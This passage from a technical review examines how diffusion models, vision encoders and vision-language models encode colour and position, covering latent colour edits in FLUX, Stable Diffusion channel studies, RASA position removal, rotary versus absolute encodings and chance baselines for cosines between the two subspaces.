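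To test this mapping, they computed a colour for every patch and compared the result with the finished image, using CIEDE2000 colour differences (ΔE). At step 10, the average colour of a wall was off by 9, compared with 23 when the VAE's decoder processed the unfinished latent. At the last step, the error was still 7 for walls and 10 for the average colour of images of objects, so the double cone is only an approximation. The error might be larger for objects because they have texture, while the reference colours came from plain images, or because their mix of colours is different.

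### Two ways to change the colour

The simpler edit is a direct shift, which finds the vector from the patches' average latent coordinates to the target colour and adds it to every patch. The alternative converts every patch to HSL, adds the same change in hue, saturation and lightness to each, and converts the results back.

Both edits move the average towards the target, but they preserve different relations between patches. Suppose two patches of a red object have the same lightness and lie at (3, 0) and (1, 0) in the hue plane, so the first is more saturated. Their average is (2, 0), and the target is a green of the same saturation as that average, at (−1, 1.73).

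| | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (3, 0): red, distance 3 | (1, 0): red, distance 1 |
| Direct shift | (0, 1.73): 90°, distance 1.73 | (−2, 1.73): 139°, distance 2.65 |
| Shift in colour coordinates | (−1.5, 2.6): 120°, distance 3 | (−0.5, 0.87): 120°, distance 1 |

The direct shift gives the two patches different hues and makes the second more saturated than the first. The other edit rotates the hue of both patches by 120°, so the object becomes evenly green and keeps its pattern of saturation.

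Early in generation, however, most of the difference between patches is noise. The patches' average is close to grey, so rotating it has little effect, and a direct shift works better. Pach and colleagues therefore blend the rotation and the shift in proportions that depend on the step, and apply the blend at step 9. To recolour a single object, they edit only the patches inside a mask, which they derive from the generator's attention to the words of the prompt.

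Like the matrix edits of encoder features, these edits act on each patch separately and cannot move content by themselves. But FLUX runs 41 more steps after the edit, which could rearrange the image, so an unchanged layout is more informative here than it is for the encoder edits.

### How well the edits work

Pach and colleagues tested the edits on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a generated object has the requested colour. For a finer test, they generated 4,080 images of 20 kinds of object in 51 colours and measured how far each object's colour was from the exact target. The table also gives the overlap between the object's outlines before and after the edit, calculated as the area inside both divided by the area inside at least one.

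| Method | Correct colour (GenEval) | ΔE | Hue error | Saturation error | Lightness error | Outline overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour specified | 9% | 42 | 86° | 59% | 21% | – |
| Colour named in prompt | 79% | 23 | 30° | 43% | 14% | 0.60 |
| Latent edit, one object | 68% | 14 | 14° | 37% | 6% | 0.78 |
| Latent edit, whole image | 72% | 16 | 18° | 33% | 9% | 0.88 |

Two hues chosen at random differ by 90° on average, so the hue was close to chance when no colour was specified. The edits raised GenEval accuracy from 9% to 72% without changing the prompt, which is strong evidence that the generator uses these directions. Naming the colour in the prompt gave slightly higher accuracy on GenEval's broad colour names, but the edits came closer to exact shades. On images of plain surfaces, editing the whole image reduced ΔE to 11 and the hue error to 8°, compared with 20 and 24°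 when the prompt specified the colour.

Saturation was the least accurate of the three. Its error on objects stayed above 30% with both edits, even though the mapping has a separate formula for saturation.

The edits changed layout less than rewriting the prompt did, as measured by outline overlap. This comparison is lenient because an image edited at step 9 shares its first steps with the original, while a new prompt affects generation from the start. A stricter control would apply a shift of the same size at the same step, but in a direction unrelated to colour. If that shift preserved outlines equally well, the high overlap would come from the timing of the edit and would not be evidence that colour is separate from layout.

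The edits also scored higher than prompts in greyscale comparisons, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.56 for the whole-image edit and 0.59 for the single-object edit, compared with 0.46 for prompts. SSIM is 1 for identical images, but a colour change can lower it even if shapes are unchanged, because greyscale images keep differences in lightness. For example, a yellow ball that turns blue becomes darker in the grey version.

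### Lightness also carries shape

When Pach and colleagues applied the direct shift alone at step 10, objects could lose their texture. They think the likely cause is unintended changes in saturation.

The geometry of the double cone makes this plausible. Suppose a grey object has patches of medium lightness (0.5) and highlights (0.9), and a direct shift moves every patch away from the axis by half of R. The medium patches reach a saturation of 50%. At a lightness of 0.9, the cone's radius is only 0.2R, so the highlights would reach 250%, which is impossible for a real colour. The shift in colour coordinates avoids this by giving the highlights 50% of the saturation possible at their own lightness. Comparing the loss of texture with the number of patches pushed outside the cone would test the explanation.

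When applied at step 50, after generation had finished, the direct shift changed little besides colour, although the new colour looked like a thin layer on the surface. The texture is therefore probably lost while the generator continues from the edited latent. With more accurate masks, Pach and colleagues also found that blended edits at steps 20 to 25 preserved fine detail better than those at step 9.

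More generally, colour and shape cannot be fully separate because, in most images, people recognise shapes partly from differences in lightness. For example, a grey ball looks round if the patches across it have lightness values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding 0.1 to every value preserves the differences, while setting every value to 0.5 produces a flat disc. Adding 0.3 would raise the brightest patch to 1.1, which is lighter than white. If the decoder limits it to 1.0, its difference from the next patch shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and part of the shading disappears.

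The method for predicting colours during generation depends on the same fact. When Pach and colleagues arranged the colours of the patches in a grid, they got a small version of the picture. The "colour" subspace therefore contains the image's coarse layout, even if its three directions are perpendicular to all the others. An editor can change the average colour of a region while keeping the differences between its patches, but removing the colour coordinates would also remove the coarse layout.

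The PCA could not have revealed this overlap, because solid-colour images contain no layout. If a VAE also used one of the three colour directions to store edges, the 400 images would give the same result.

### Shape in the colour channels of Stable Diffusion

*Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024), an early study of Stable Diffusion 1.5, reports that two matrices can approximate how the VAE converts latents to RGB at low resolution, and that all four channels contribute to colour. It concludes that the colour and spatial dimensions seem independent.

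Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, tested colour and shape separately and found that the two overlap. They first applied PCA to 300 solid-colour images, and three components accounted for 54.6%, 31.7% and 13.5% of the variance. This is less striking than the FLUX result because the latent has only four channels. The first component followed intensity and drew mainly on channels 1 and 2. The other two drew mainly on channels 3 and 4 and formed a circle of hues, with one axis running from green to magenta and the other from blue to orange.

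To study shape, they encoded 80 grey images of simple patterns, set some of the channels to zero and decoded the rest. They used SSIM to measure how similar each result was to the original, on a scale from 0% for an empty latent to 100% for the complete one.

| Channels kept | Main role in the colour test | Structure recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intensity | 71.7% |
| 2 | Intensity | 4.4% |
| 3 | Green to magenta | about 0.5% |
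| 4 | Blue to orange | 55.6% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | All except blue to orange | 90.2% |
| 1, 2 and 4 | All except green to magenta | 97.9% |

Channel 4 recovered more than half of the structure in images without colour. Changing this channel to turn an object from blue to orange could therefore also affect the object's shape. Channel 3 appears to carry much less structure. Its figure here is calculated from the SSIM values because the 4.34% that Arias and colleagues print does not match them.

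The percentages exaggerate the differences, since the complete latent reached an SSIM of only 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the empty one. Squared error also gives a different ranking, in which channel 3 alone did better than all four together. Setting channels to zero can create latents unlike any in the decoder's training, so some of the damage may not reflect missing information about shape. The evidence suggests overlap in channel 4, but the exact shares are unreliable.

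### Small and large edits to natural images

Santamaria and colleagues used natural images, which contain both colour and layout. They tested the VAEs of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and FLUX.2, whose latents have between 4 and 32 channels. They added a constant to one channel at every position, decoded the result, and compared it with the unedited reconstruction.

Small offsets changed only the colour, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. Santamaria and colleagues measured this by comparing greyscale versions of the images using a form of SSIM that ignores overall brightness. As the offset grew, the colour difference increased steadily, while structural similarity stayed near 1 at first and then dropped.

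The drop at large offsets has two possible causes. The channels may store colour and structure together, as the results for channel 4 of Stable Diffusion suggest, or a large offset in any direction may produce a latent that the decoder cannot handle. Testing offsets of equal size along directions that hardly affect colour would help to distinguish these causes.

Most single channels moved the image along a mixture of colours, and two channels could both turn it green. Santamaria and colleagues recovered three clearer directions by measuring how each channel changed an object's position in CIELAB and then decomposing the table of changes, much as in PCA. One direction controls lightness, and the other two each control a pair of opponent colours, roughly red-green and blue-yellow.

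These are also the directions that separate the colour values of natural images into uncorrelated parts. A pixel's red, green and blue values usually rise and fall together with the light, so brightness varies most, and the two opponent axes describe the remaining variation. In small autoencoders that Santamaria and colleagues trained with only three channels, the channels lined up with these axes. A known reason for this in VAEs is that the encoder adds independent noise to each channel, which favours some orientations of the axes over others. But the same alignment appeared in plain autoencoders, which have no such noise and could rotate their channels without changing the reconstruction.

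To find out which image patterns affect the latent most, they also approximated each encoder with a matrix fitted to a million small pieces of photographs. Grey patterns and two pairs of opponent colours were among the strongest in all five VAEs. When each VAE decoded the approximated latents of these small pieces, the approximation explained 40% of the output on average, but none of it for Stable Diffusion 3. On larger images, it explained 66% on average.

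The decoder is not linear, so the same displacement along the three directions has different effects on different starting colours. To edit generated images, Santamaria and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the displacement needed to get from one CIELAB colour to another. On prompts that specified exact web colours, this raised FLUX's accuracy from 5.9% to 81.2%, compared with 52.0% for an earlier method, NumColor. On a second set of colours, NumColor was more accurate (48.0% compared with 43.2%). Santamaria and colleagues acknowledge that large displacements still distort the object.

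### Colour channels in an earlier generator

Researchers found colour controls in generators before text-to-image models were common. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN2 has 9,088 "style channels", numbers that adjust its layers for each image, and 3,040 of them act on the layers that convert internal features into RGB.

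Random changes to these 3,040 channels affected only colour, not shape. This separation is largely due to the architecture, because the output of the RGB layers goes straight into the image and never returns to the layers that build shapes. None of the channels acted only on a particular part of the image, such as the hair.

Other style channels did control the colour of one feature. To find them, Wu and colleagues compared the average style of 1,000 example images with the average of all generated images, much like the centroid method for VLMs. For some attributes, 10 to 30 examples were enough. A single channel controlled both black and blond hair, and others controlled grey hair and lipstick. Edits to grey hair and lipstick changed other features of the face less than edits made with two earlier methods. Unlike the colour directions in FLUX, which apply to any object, each of these channels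 is specific to a particular feature. Wu and colleagues found no single channel for brown hair. Brown lies between black and blond, so it may be a middle value of the channel for those two.

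## How position is stored, and whether colour is separate from it

Colour edits show which directions carry colour. Testing whether those directions are orthogonal to position also requires finding the position subspace, from which a linear probe can read a token's row and column. Researchers have looked for this subspace mostly for reasons unrelated to colour, such as making features depend less on image position.

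### Finding the position subspace and removing it

In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) introduced an open-source encoder built on DINOv2's training method and a way to remove position from its tokens. To show why an encoder might need this, they sorted patches from everyday photographs into 65,000 clusters of similar DINOv2 tokens. Many clusters contained patches from one fixed place in the image, whereas a grass cluster based only on content would contain patches from many places.

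Their method, RASA (removal of absolute spatial attributes), starts from a trained encoder and repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear predictor of each token's row and column, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For tokens **z**ᵢ with true coordinates **y**ᵢ, it minimises the average of ‖σ(W**z**ᵢ) − **y**ᵢ‖². W has two rows of weights, and σ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1.
2. Scale the first row of W to length 1, which gives **u**₁. Subtract from the second row its component along **u**₁ and scale the remainder to length 1, which gives **u**₂.
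3. Subtract each token's projection onto the plane of **u**₁ and **u**₂:

**z**ᵢ′ = **z**ᵢ − (**z**ᵢ · **u**₁)**u**₁ − (**z**ᵢ · **u**₂)**u**₂.

The next round trains a new predictor on the new tokens, and the process stops when the prediction error levels off. Venkataramanan and colleagues used eight rounds. Each round multiplies every token by the matrix I − **u**₁**u**₁ᵀ − **u**₂**u**₂ᵀ, so a developer can combine all the rounds into one matrix and merge it into the encoder's last layer. Eight rounds remove at most 16 of the 768 dimensions in a base-sized model.

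RASA made the location of patches within a cluster more varied. Its effect on segmentation, the task of labelling every region of an image, was small. This table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions for the base-sized model, in percent:

| Test | Dataset | Without RASA | With RASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context segmentation | Pascal VOC | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| In-context segmentation | ADE20K | 35.0 | 35.3 |
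| Linear segmentation | Pascal VOC | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Linear segmentation | ADE20K | 46.0 | 46.0 |

In-context segmentation finds the labelled patches with the most similar tokens and copies their labels. Position information can cause errors, because it increases the distance between the tokens of two patches of grass in opposite corners. Linear segmentation trains a layer on the tokens, and that layer can learn to ignore position, which may explain why RASA made no difference there. The in-context gains are no larger than the effect of changing RASA's settings. With two rounds instead of eight, the scores were 76.2 and 34.5, no better than without RASA.

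### Does removing position also remove colour?

The segmentation scores are poor evidence that RASA keeps colour, because many objects are recognisable without it. The earlier three-part token shows how removing position could distort colour while preserving shape. A red object in column 5 had the token 2**a** + 3**s** + 5**p**, and the position direction **p** had a dot product of 0.6 with the red direction **a**. A position predictor trained on objects of many colours learns the direction **p** − 0.6**a**. Removing that direction turns the token into 5**a** + 3**s**, while a red object in column 0 keeps its token, 2**a** + 3**s**, so the difference in column now appears as a difference in redness.

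In the next round, the best remaining predictor of the column is **a**, although it is less accurate because its value also depends on the object's colour. Removing **a** leaves 3**s** for a red object in any column, and also for a cyan object, whose colour part is −2**a**. Red and cyan objects now have identical tokens, which a test on shapes would not detect.

Using **p** itself would avoid this. An experimenter can estimate **p** from the average change in the tokens when an object moves, instead of from a predictor's weights. Subtracting each token's component along **p** removes the column in one step. The subtraction also reduces the red object's value along **a** from 2 to 1.28, but all values along **a** shrink by the same factor, so a new colour probe could correct for it.

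In photographs, sky is usually at the top and grass at the bottom, so a position predictor can use blue to predict a high row and green to predict a low one. RASA would then remove part of the colour subspace as if it were position. Flipping half of the training photographs upside down would remove this correlation between colour and row.

To test whether removing the position directions also removes colour, an experimenter could colour objects at random and probe for their surface colour before and after the removal. A new probe trained on the edited tokens would show whether they still contain colour information, while the old probe, applied unchanged, would show whether the colours kept their original values. Both results need a control that removes the same number of directions, with the same variance, but unrelated to position. The test should also include background tokens, since encoders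 differ in how well they keep object and background colour.

### Position in DINOv2, layer by layer

Fel and colleagues measured how the position subspace of DINOv2 changes with depth. Each image gave a 16 by 16 grid of patch tokens. At each layer, they trained linear decoders to identify which of the 256 positions a token came from and counted the dimensions that the decoders' weight vectors span.

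The decoders were almost perfect in early layers and could recover a token's exact position up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed. Their weights spanned many dimensions at first, but the number fell steadily, and in the final layers the weights lay close to a plane. Fel and colleagues compare the early layers to place cells in the brain, each of which responds to one location, and the late layers to another kind of brain code, with one axis for horizontal position and one for vertical.

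The collapse in accuracy suggests that neighbouring positions ended up close together compared with the variation caused by image content. The flattening alone does not explain it, since linear scores can pick out every point of a grid in a plane if the points are far enough apart.

Position also accounts for little of the variation within an image. When Fel and colleagues applied PCA to the tokens of single images, position corresponded to about the third to fifth components, so the first two mostly described something else. Three of the 32,000 features in their sparse autoencoder were active across the whole dataset, but only weakly, and these encoded whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

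In maps of the leading components, the tokens changed smoothly across the image, and the transitions often followed the outlines of objects. The maps stayed largely the same after Fel and colleagues removed the position directions. They take this as evidence that each token blends a few landmarks, their proposed alternative to fixed feature directions. The evidence fits other explanations too. Neighbouring patches often belong to the same object and share its colour and texture, so we would expect smooth maps from content alone. Some position information may also have remained, because the directions they removed came from decoder weights, as in RASA.

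A two-dimensional position subspace can be consistent with the eight rounds that RASA needed. Two directions of decoder weights need not capture the whole position part of a token, as the example with **p** − 0.6**a** shows, and later rounds can find what is left. The models also differed, and Venkataramanan and colleagues chose the number of rounds for their own encoder.

### Absolute and rotary position encodings

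DINOv2 adds a learned position embedding to each token at the input, which is an absolute encoding. Many newer encoders, including DINOv3, use rotary encodings, which add nothing to the tokens. They instead divide each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. If R(θ) is a rotation by θ, and α sets how fast the angle grows, the contribution of one pair to the attention score between patches in rows r₁ and r₂ is

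(R(αr₁)**q**) · (R(αr₂)**k**) = **q** · R(α(r₂ − r₁))**k**.

With rotary position encoding, the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between their rows but not on the rows themselves. Attention adds unrotated values to the tokens, so position affects a token only through the attention weights.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compared four encoders with absolute position encodings and four with rotary ones. They mainly measured the rank correlation between two tokens' similarity and their closeness on the grid. Neighbouring patches look alike, which could also produce this correlation, so they shuffled the patches' content while leaving the position signal in place. Any remaining correlation had to come from position.

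The models with absolute encodings stored position as explicit features near the input. Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on the tokens entering the third of the 12 layers. About 20 of these features encoded rows or columns. In a supervised ViT, most of them covered one or two adjacent rows or columns each, and together they covered the grid in order. When the researchers set the row features to zero, the share of variance in row position that a linear probe could explain fell to 51%, while the column probe still explained at least 92% of the variance in column position.

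Setting all of these features to zero cut a probe's accuracy at identifying a token's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing the same number of random features left it at 99.1%. However, a sparse autoencoder reproduces tokens imperfectly, and when Mannes and colleagues added back what it had missed, accuracy recovered to between 57% and 93% across the four models. The 20 or so features therefore hold most of the orderly spatial structure, but not all the position information a probe can use.

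To test whether the models use these features, the researchers swapped them between patches and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Swapping features with the same patch of another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping them between patches of the same image, which scrambles the encoded position without changing any pixels, lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more. In one case, the model's answer changed from a coffee pot to a water jug. A colour edit that also altered these features early in the network could therefore change which object the model recognises.

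The rotary models had no comparable features. Half of each attention head's rotations depend on the row and half on the column, and Mannes and colleagues turned off each half separately. Without the row rotations, a row probe fell to chance, while a column probe stayed within seven points of its normal accuracy. The reverse happened without the column rotations. Because rotations encode only distances between patches, the models also need a reference point to determine absolute position, and the image border seems to provide it. After four layers, row and column probes were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the border but only 14% to 56% in the interior.

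Rotary models can also rebuild position after losing it. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and left them on in the last six, the later layers recovered 50% to 71% of the spatial structure. A few attention heads were responsible for much of this recovery, and most of them restored mainly rows or mainly columns. In the absolute models, spatial structure did not return once its features were gone, because those models add position only once.

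The position information a probe can read from a model may not be the information the model uses. In a further model, trained with both encodings, turning off the rotations slightly raised a probe's accuracy at identifying a token's exact position (from 85.1% to 88.6%) but cut classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%.

The question of whether encoders separate colour from position therefore has no single answer. At the input of an absolute model, the token contains both colour and position, so the angle between them can be measured. At the input of a rotary model, the token contains no position information, so the question doesn't apply until attention has added some. If a colour edit in an early layer damaged position information, a rotary model might repair some of the damage, while an absolute model would probably carry it to the output.

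These results apply to small and base-sized models, and only one pair of them shared a training recipe. The models included DINOv3 but not CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2, which feature in most of the colour studies.

### Spatial codes in vision-language models

A VLM has to connect a position in the image with a word in the question. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced this step with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They ran each model on a photograph and its mirror image, then copied the internal vectors of some tokens from one run to the other at a chosen layer. Copying the image tokens at early layers changed the answer, as did copying all the text tokens at later layers. Copying only the words for the two objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, so object words seem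 to pick up their positions there.

To extract the position code, Kang and colleagues placed objects at 16 points of a 4 by 4 grid. Let φ(o, i, j) be the vector of the word for object o when the object is at grid point (i, j). They subtracted each object's average over the grid and then averaged over all N objects:

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)].

The subtraction removes the word's general meaning, and the 16 remaining vectors formed an approximate grid. Averaging the differences between columns gives a horizontal direction, and averaging those between rows gives a vertical one.

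Adding one of these codes to an object's word and subtracting the opposite one should change where the model places the object. Across 11 VLMs, such edits reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64.5% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The codes clearly influence the answers, but the edits were large enough that even random vectors often reversed the preference.

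Kang and colleagues explain the codes with a simplified model of attention. When a word attends to an object's image token **x**, the attention head adds M**x** to the word's vector, where M is a fixed matrix. If **x** is the sum of a content part and a position part, subtracting the average over positions leaves only M times the position part. A linear fit with only three dimensions from the position encodings to the codes explained at least about 85% of the variance, which supports this account.

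The same matrix M also copies the object's colour. M need not preserve angles, so colour and position could be perpendicular in the image tokens but overlap in the word's vector, or the reverse. Measuring the angle between them therefore requires colour and position vectors from the same layer and the same tokens. The colour vectors that Savietto and colleagues used for steering come from image tokens at the language model's input, so their dot products with these spatial codes would have no clear meaning.

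In one of two experiments involving colour, a control for the mirror test, Kang and colleagues changed an image's colours instead of mirroring it, and the result was mostly noise. Their measure divides the change caused by copying vectors by the change caused by altering the image. Recolouring probably has little effect on whether a model answers "left" or "right", so the measure divides by a number close to zero. The raw change in the answer would have been more useful, because it shows directly whether recolouring disturbs perceived position.

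The other experiment used 100 pairs of images in which two objects stayed in place but had opposite colours. In middle layers, copying the vectors of colour words from one run to the other changed the model's answers much more than copying those of other words did. In one example, copying the vector of the word "backpack" had no effect. Kang and colleagues suggest that a colour word stores the location of its colour, and that the model matches this location with that of the object. The colour word could instead store which object has the colour, without using location. Extracting position codes from the colour words and checking whether they form a grid would help decide between these explanations.

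The spatial axes are not always separate from each other. In some of the models, the horizontal and vertical directions were highly correlated. In LLaVA, an open VLM, horizontal codes had no effect on answers about "above" and "below", but codes that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely. If a colour vector overlaps with LLaVA's vertical direction, changing the colour might affect both apparent height and apparent depth.

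### The angle to expect by chance

A small cosine between colour and position can easily arise by chance in a space with 768 dimensions. If the position subspace is a plane, we can choose the axes so that the first two lie in it. The squares of a random unit vector's 768 coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/768. The squared cosine between the vector and the plane is the sum of the first two squares, so it averages 2/768, or 0.0026. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.05 and an angle of 87°.

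Chance rarely produces a much larger value. The probability that the squared cosine exceeds t is (1 − t)³⁸³, so the cosine lies between 0.012 and 0.088 in 90% of cases. A cosine of 0.05 between a red direction and the position plane would rule out a strong overlap, but it would not show that training had separated colour from position, because an unrelated direction would typically give a similar value.

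The baseline rises with the size of the position subspace. For k dimensions, the average squared cosine is k/768.

| Position subspace | Dimensions | Average squared cosine | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column axes | 2 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Directions from eight rounds of RASA | up to 16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| All differences between places in a 14 by 14 grid | up to 195 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

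DINOv2's position subspace has many dimensions in early layers and about two in the last ones. The overlap with colour could therefore fall with depth simply because the position subspace shrinks.

The calculation also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is unrealistic for trained features. The singular values of the directions that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 decay sharply, so the directions are concentrated in a small part of the space. If colour and position both lay within the same 50 dimensions, the typical cosine by chance would be 0.2, and a measured value of 0.05 would be good evidence of separation. Uselis and colleagues found an average of 0.32 between attributes in an encoder with random weights, which suggests that 0.05 is too low a baseline for real tokens.

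Even a small cosine between the colour direction and **p** can matter if colour changes are large and position differences are small. Suppose a change from red to green moves a token by 10 in a direction whose cosine with **p** is 0.05. The token's value along **p** then changes by 0.5. If neighbouring columns differ by only 0.25 along **p**, the object appears to move by two columns. This is a realistic concern in DINOv2, whose position features are weak, so the overlap is easier to interpret in columns than in degrees.

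### Measuring colour against position directly

In a model with absolute position encodings, the angle between the colour and position subspaces at the input depends only on the weights, so measuring it requires no images. The matrix that maps pixels to tokens turns plain red, green and blue squares into three vectors, which span the subspace for a patch's average colour. The learned position embeddings, minus their mean, span the position subspace. The angle between the two would show whether the trained network already separates colour from position at its input.

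Deeper layers require an experiment with paired images:

1. Recolour a varied set of photographs without changing anything else. Subtract the tokens at the same place before and after, and use PCA to find the three directions in which these differences vary most. These are the colour directions **a**₁, **a**₂ and **a**₃.
2. Shift the original photographs by whole patches, so that the same content falls in a different square. Subtract the tokens that cover the same content, leaving out those near the border. PCA on these differences gives the position directions **p**ⱼ.
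3. Compute the average squared cosine between the two subspaces, (1/3) Σᵢ Σⱼ (**a**ᵢ · **p**ⱼ)², and the largest cosine between any colour direction and any position direction.
4. Repeat the measurement in the same architecture with random weights, and in the trained model with another property, such as texture, in place of colour.

This design uses changes in the tokens instead of probe weights, and pairing the images removes the correlation between blue and the top of a photograph.

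An average cosine can hide an overlap in one colour direction, so the largest cosine is needed. For instance, hue might be perpendicular to position while lightness is not, if the encoder has learned that photographs tend to be brighter at the top. Lightness should have its own result in any case, because it also carries information about shape.

Measurement error would make colour and position look more separate than they are. Random error in a colour direction tends to turn it towards an unrelated direction, which is nearly perpendicular to the position directions. An experimenter can check for this by estimating the colour direction separately from each half of the images. If the cosine between the two estimates is r, the cosine measured between either estimate and a position direction is about √r times the true value. With r = 0.5, a true cosine of 0.3 would appear as 0.21.

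Finally, the angle should predict how a colour edit affects position. To test this, an experimenter could apply the red-blue swap or a change along a steering vector, and compare a position probe's output before and after. The probe has to read the edited tokens, since a token-wise edit cannot move content in a reconstructed image. In a VLM, the experimenter could recolour an object's image tokens and measure how far the representation of the object's word moves along the horizontal and vertical directions of Kang and colleagues. Random edits of the same size would show how much movement to expect from any edit of that size.
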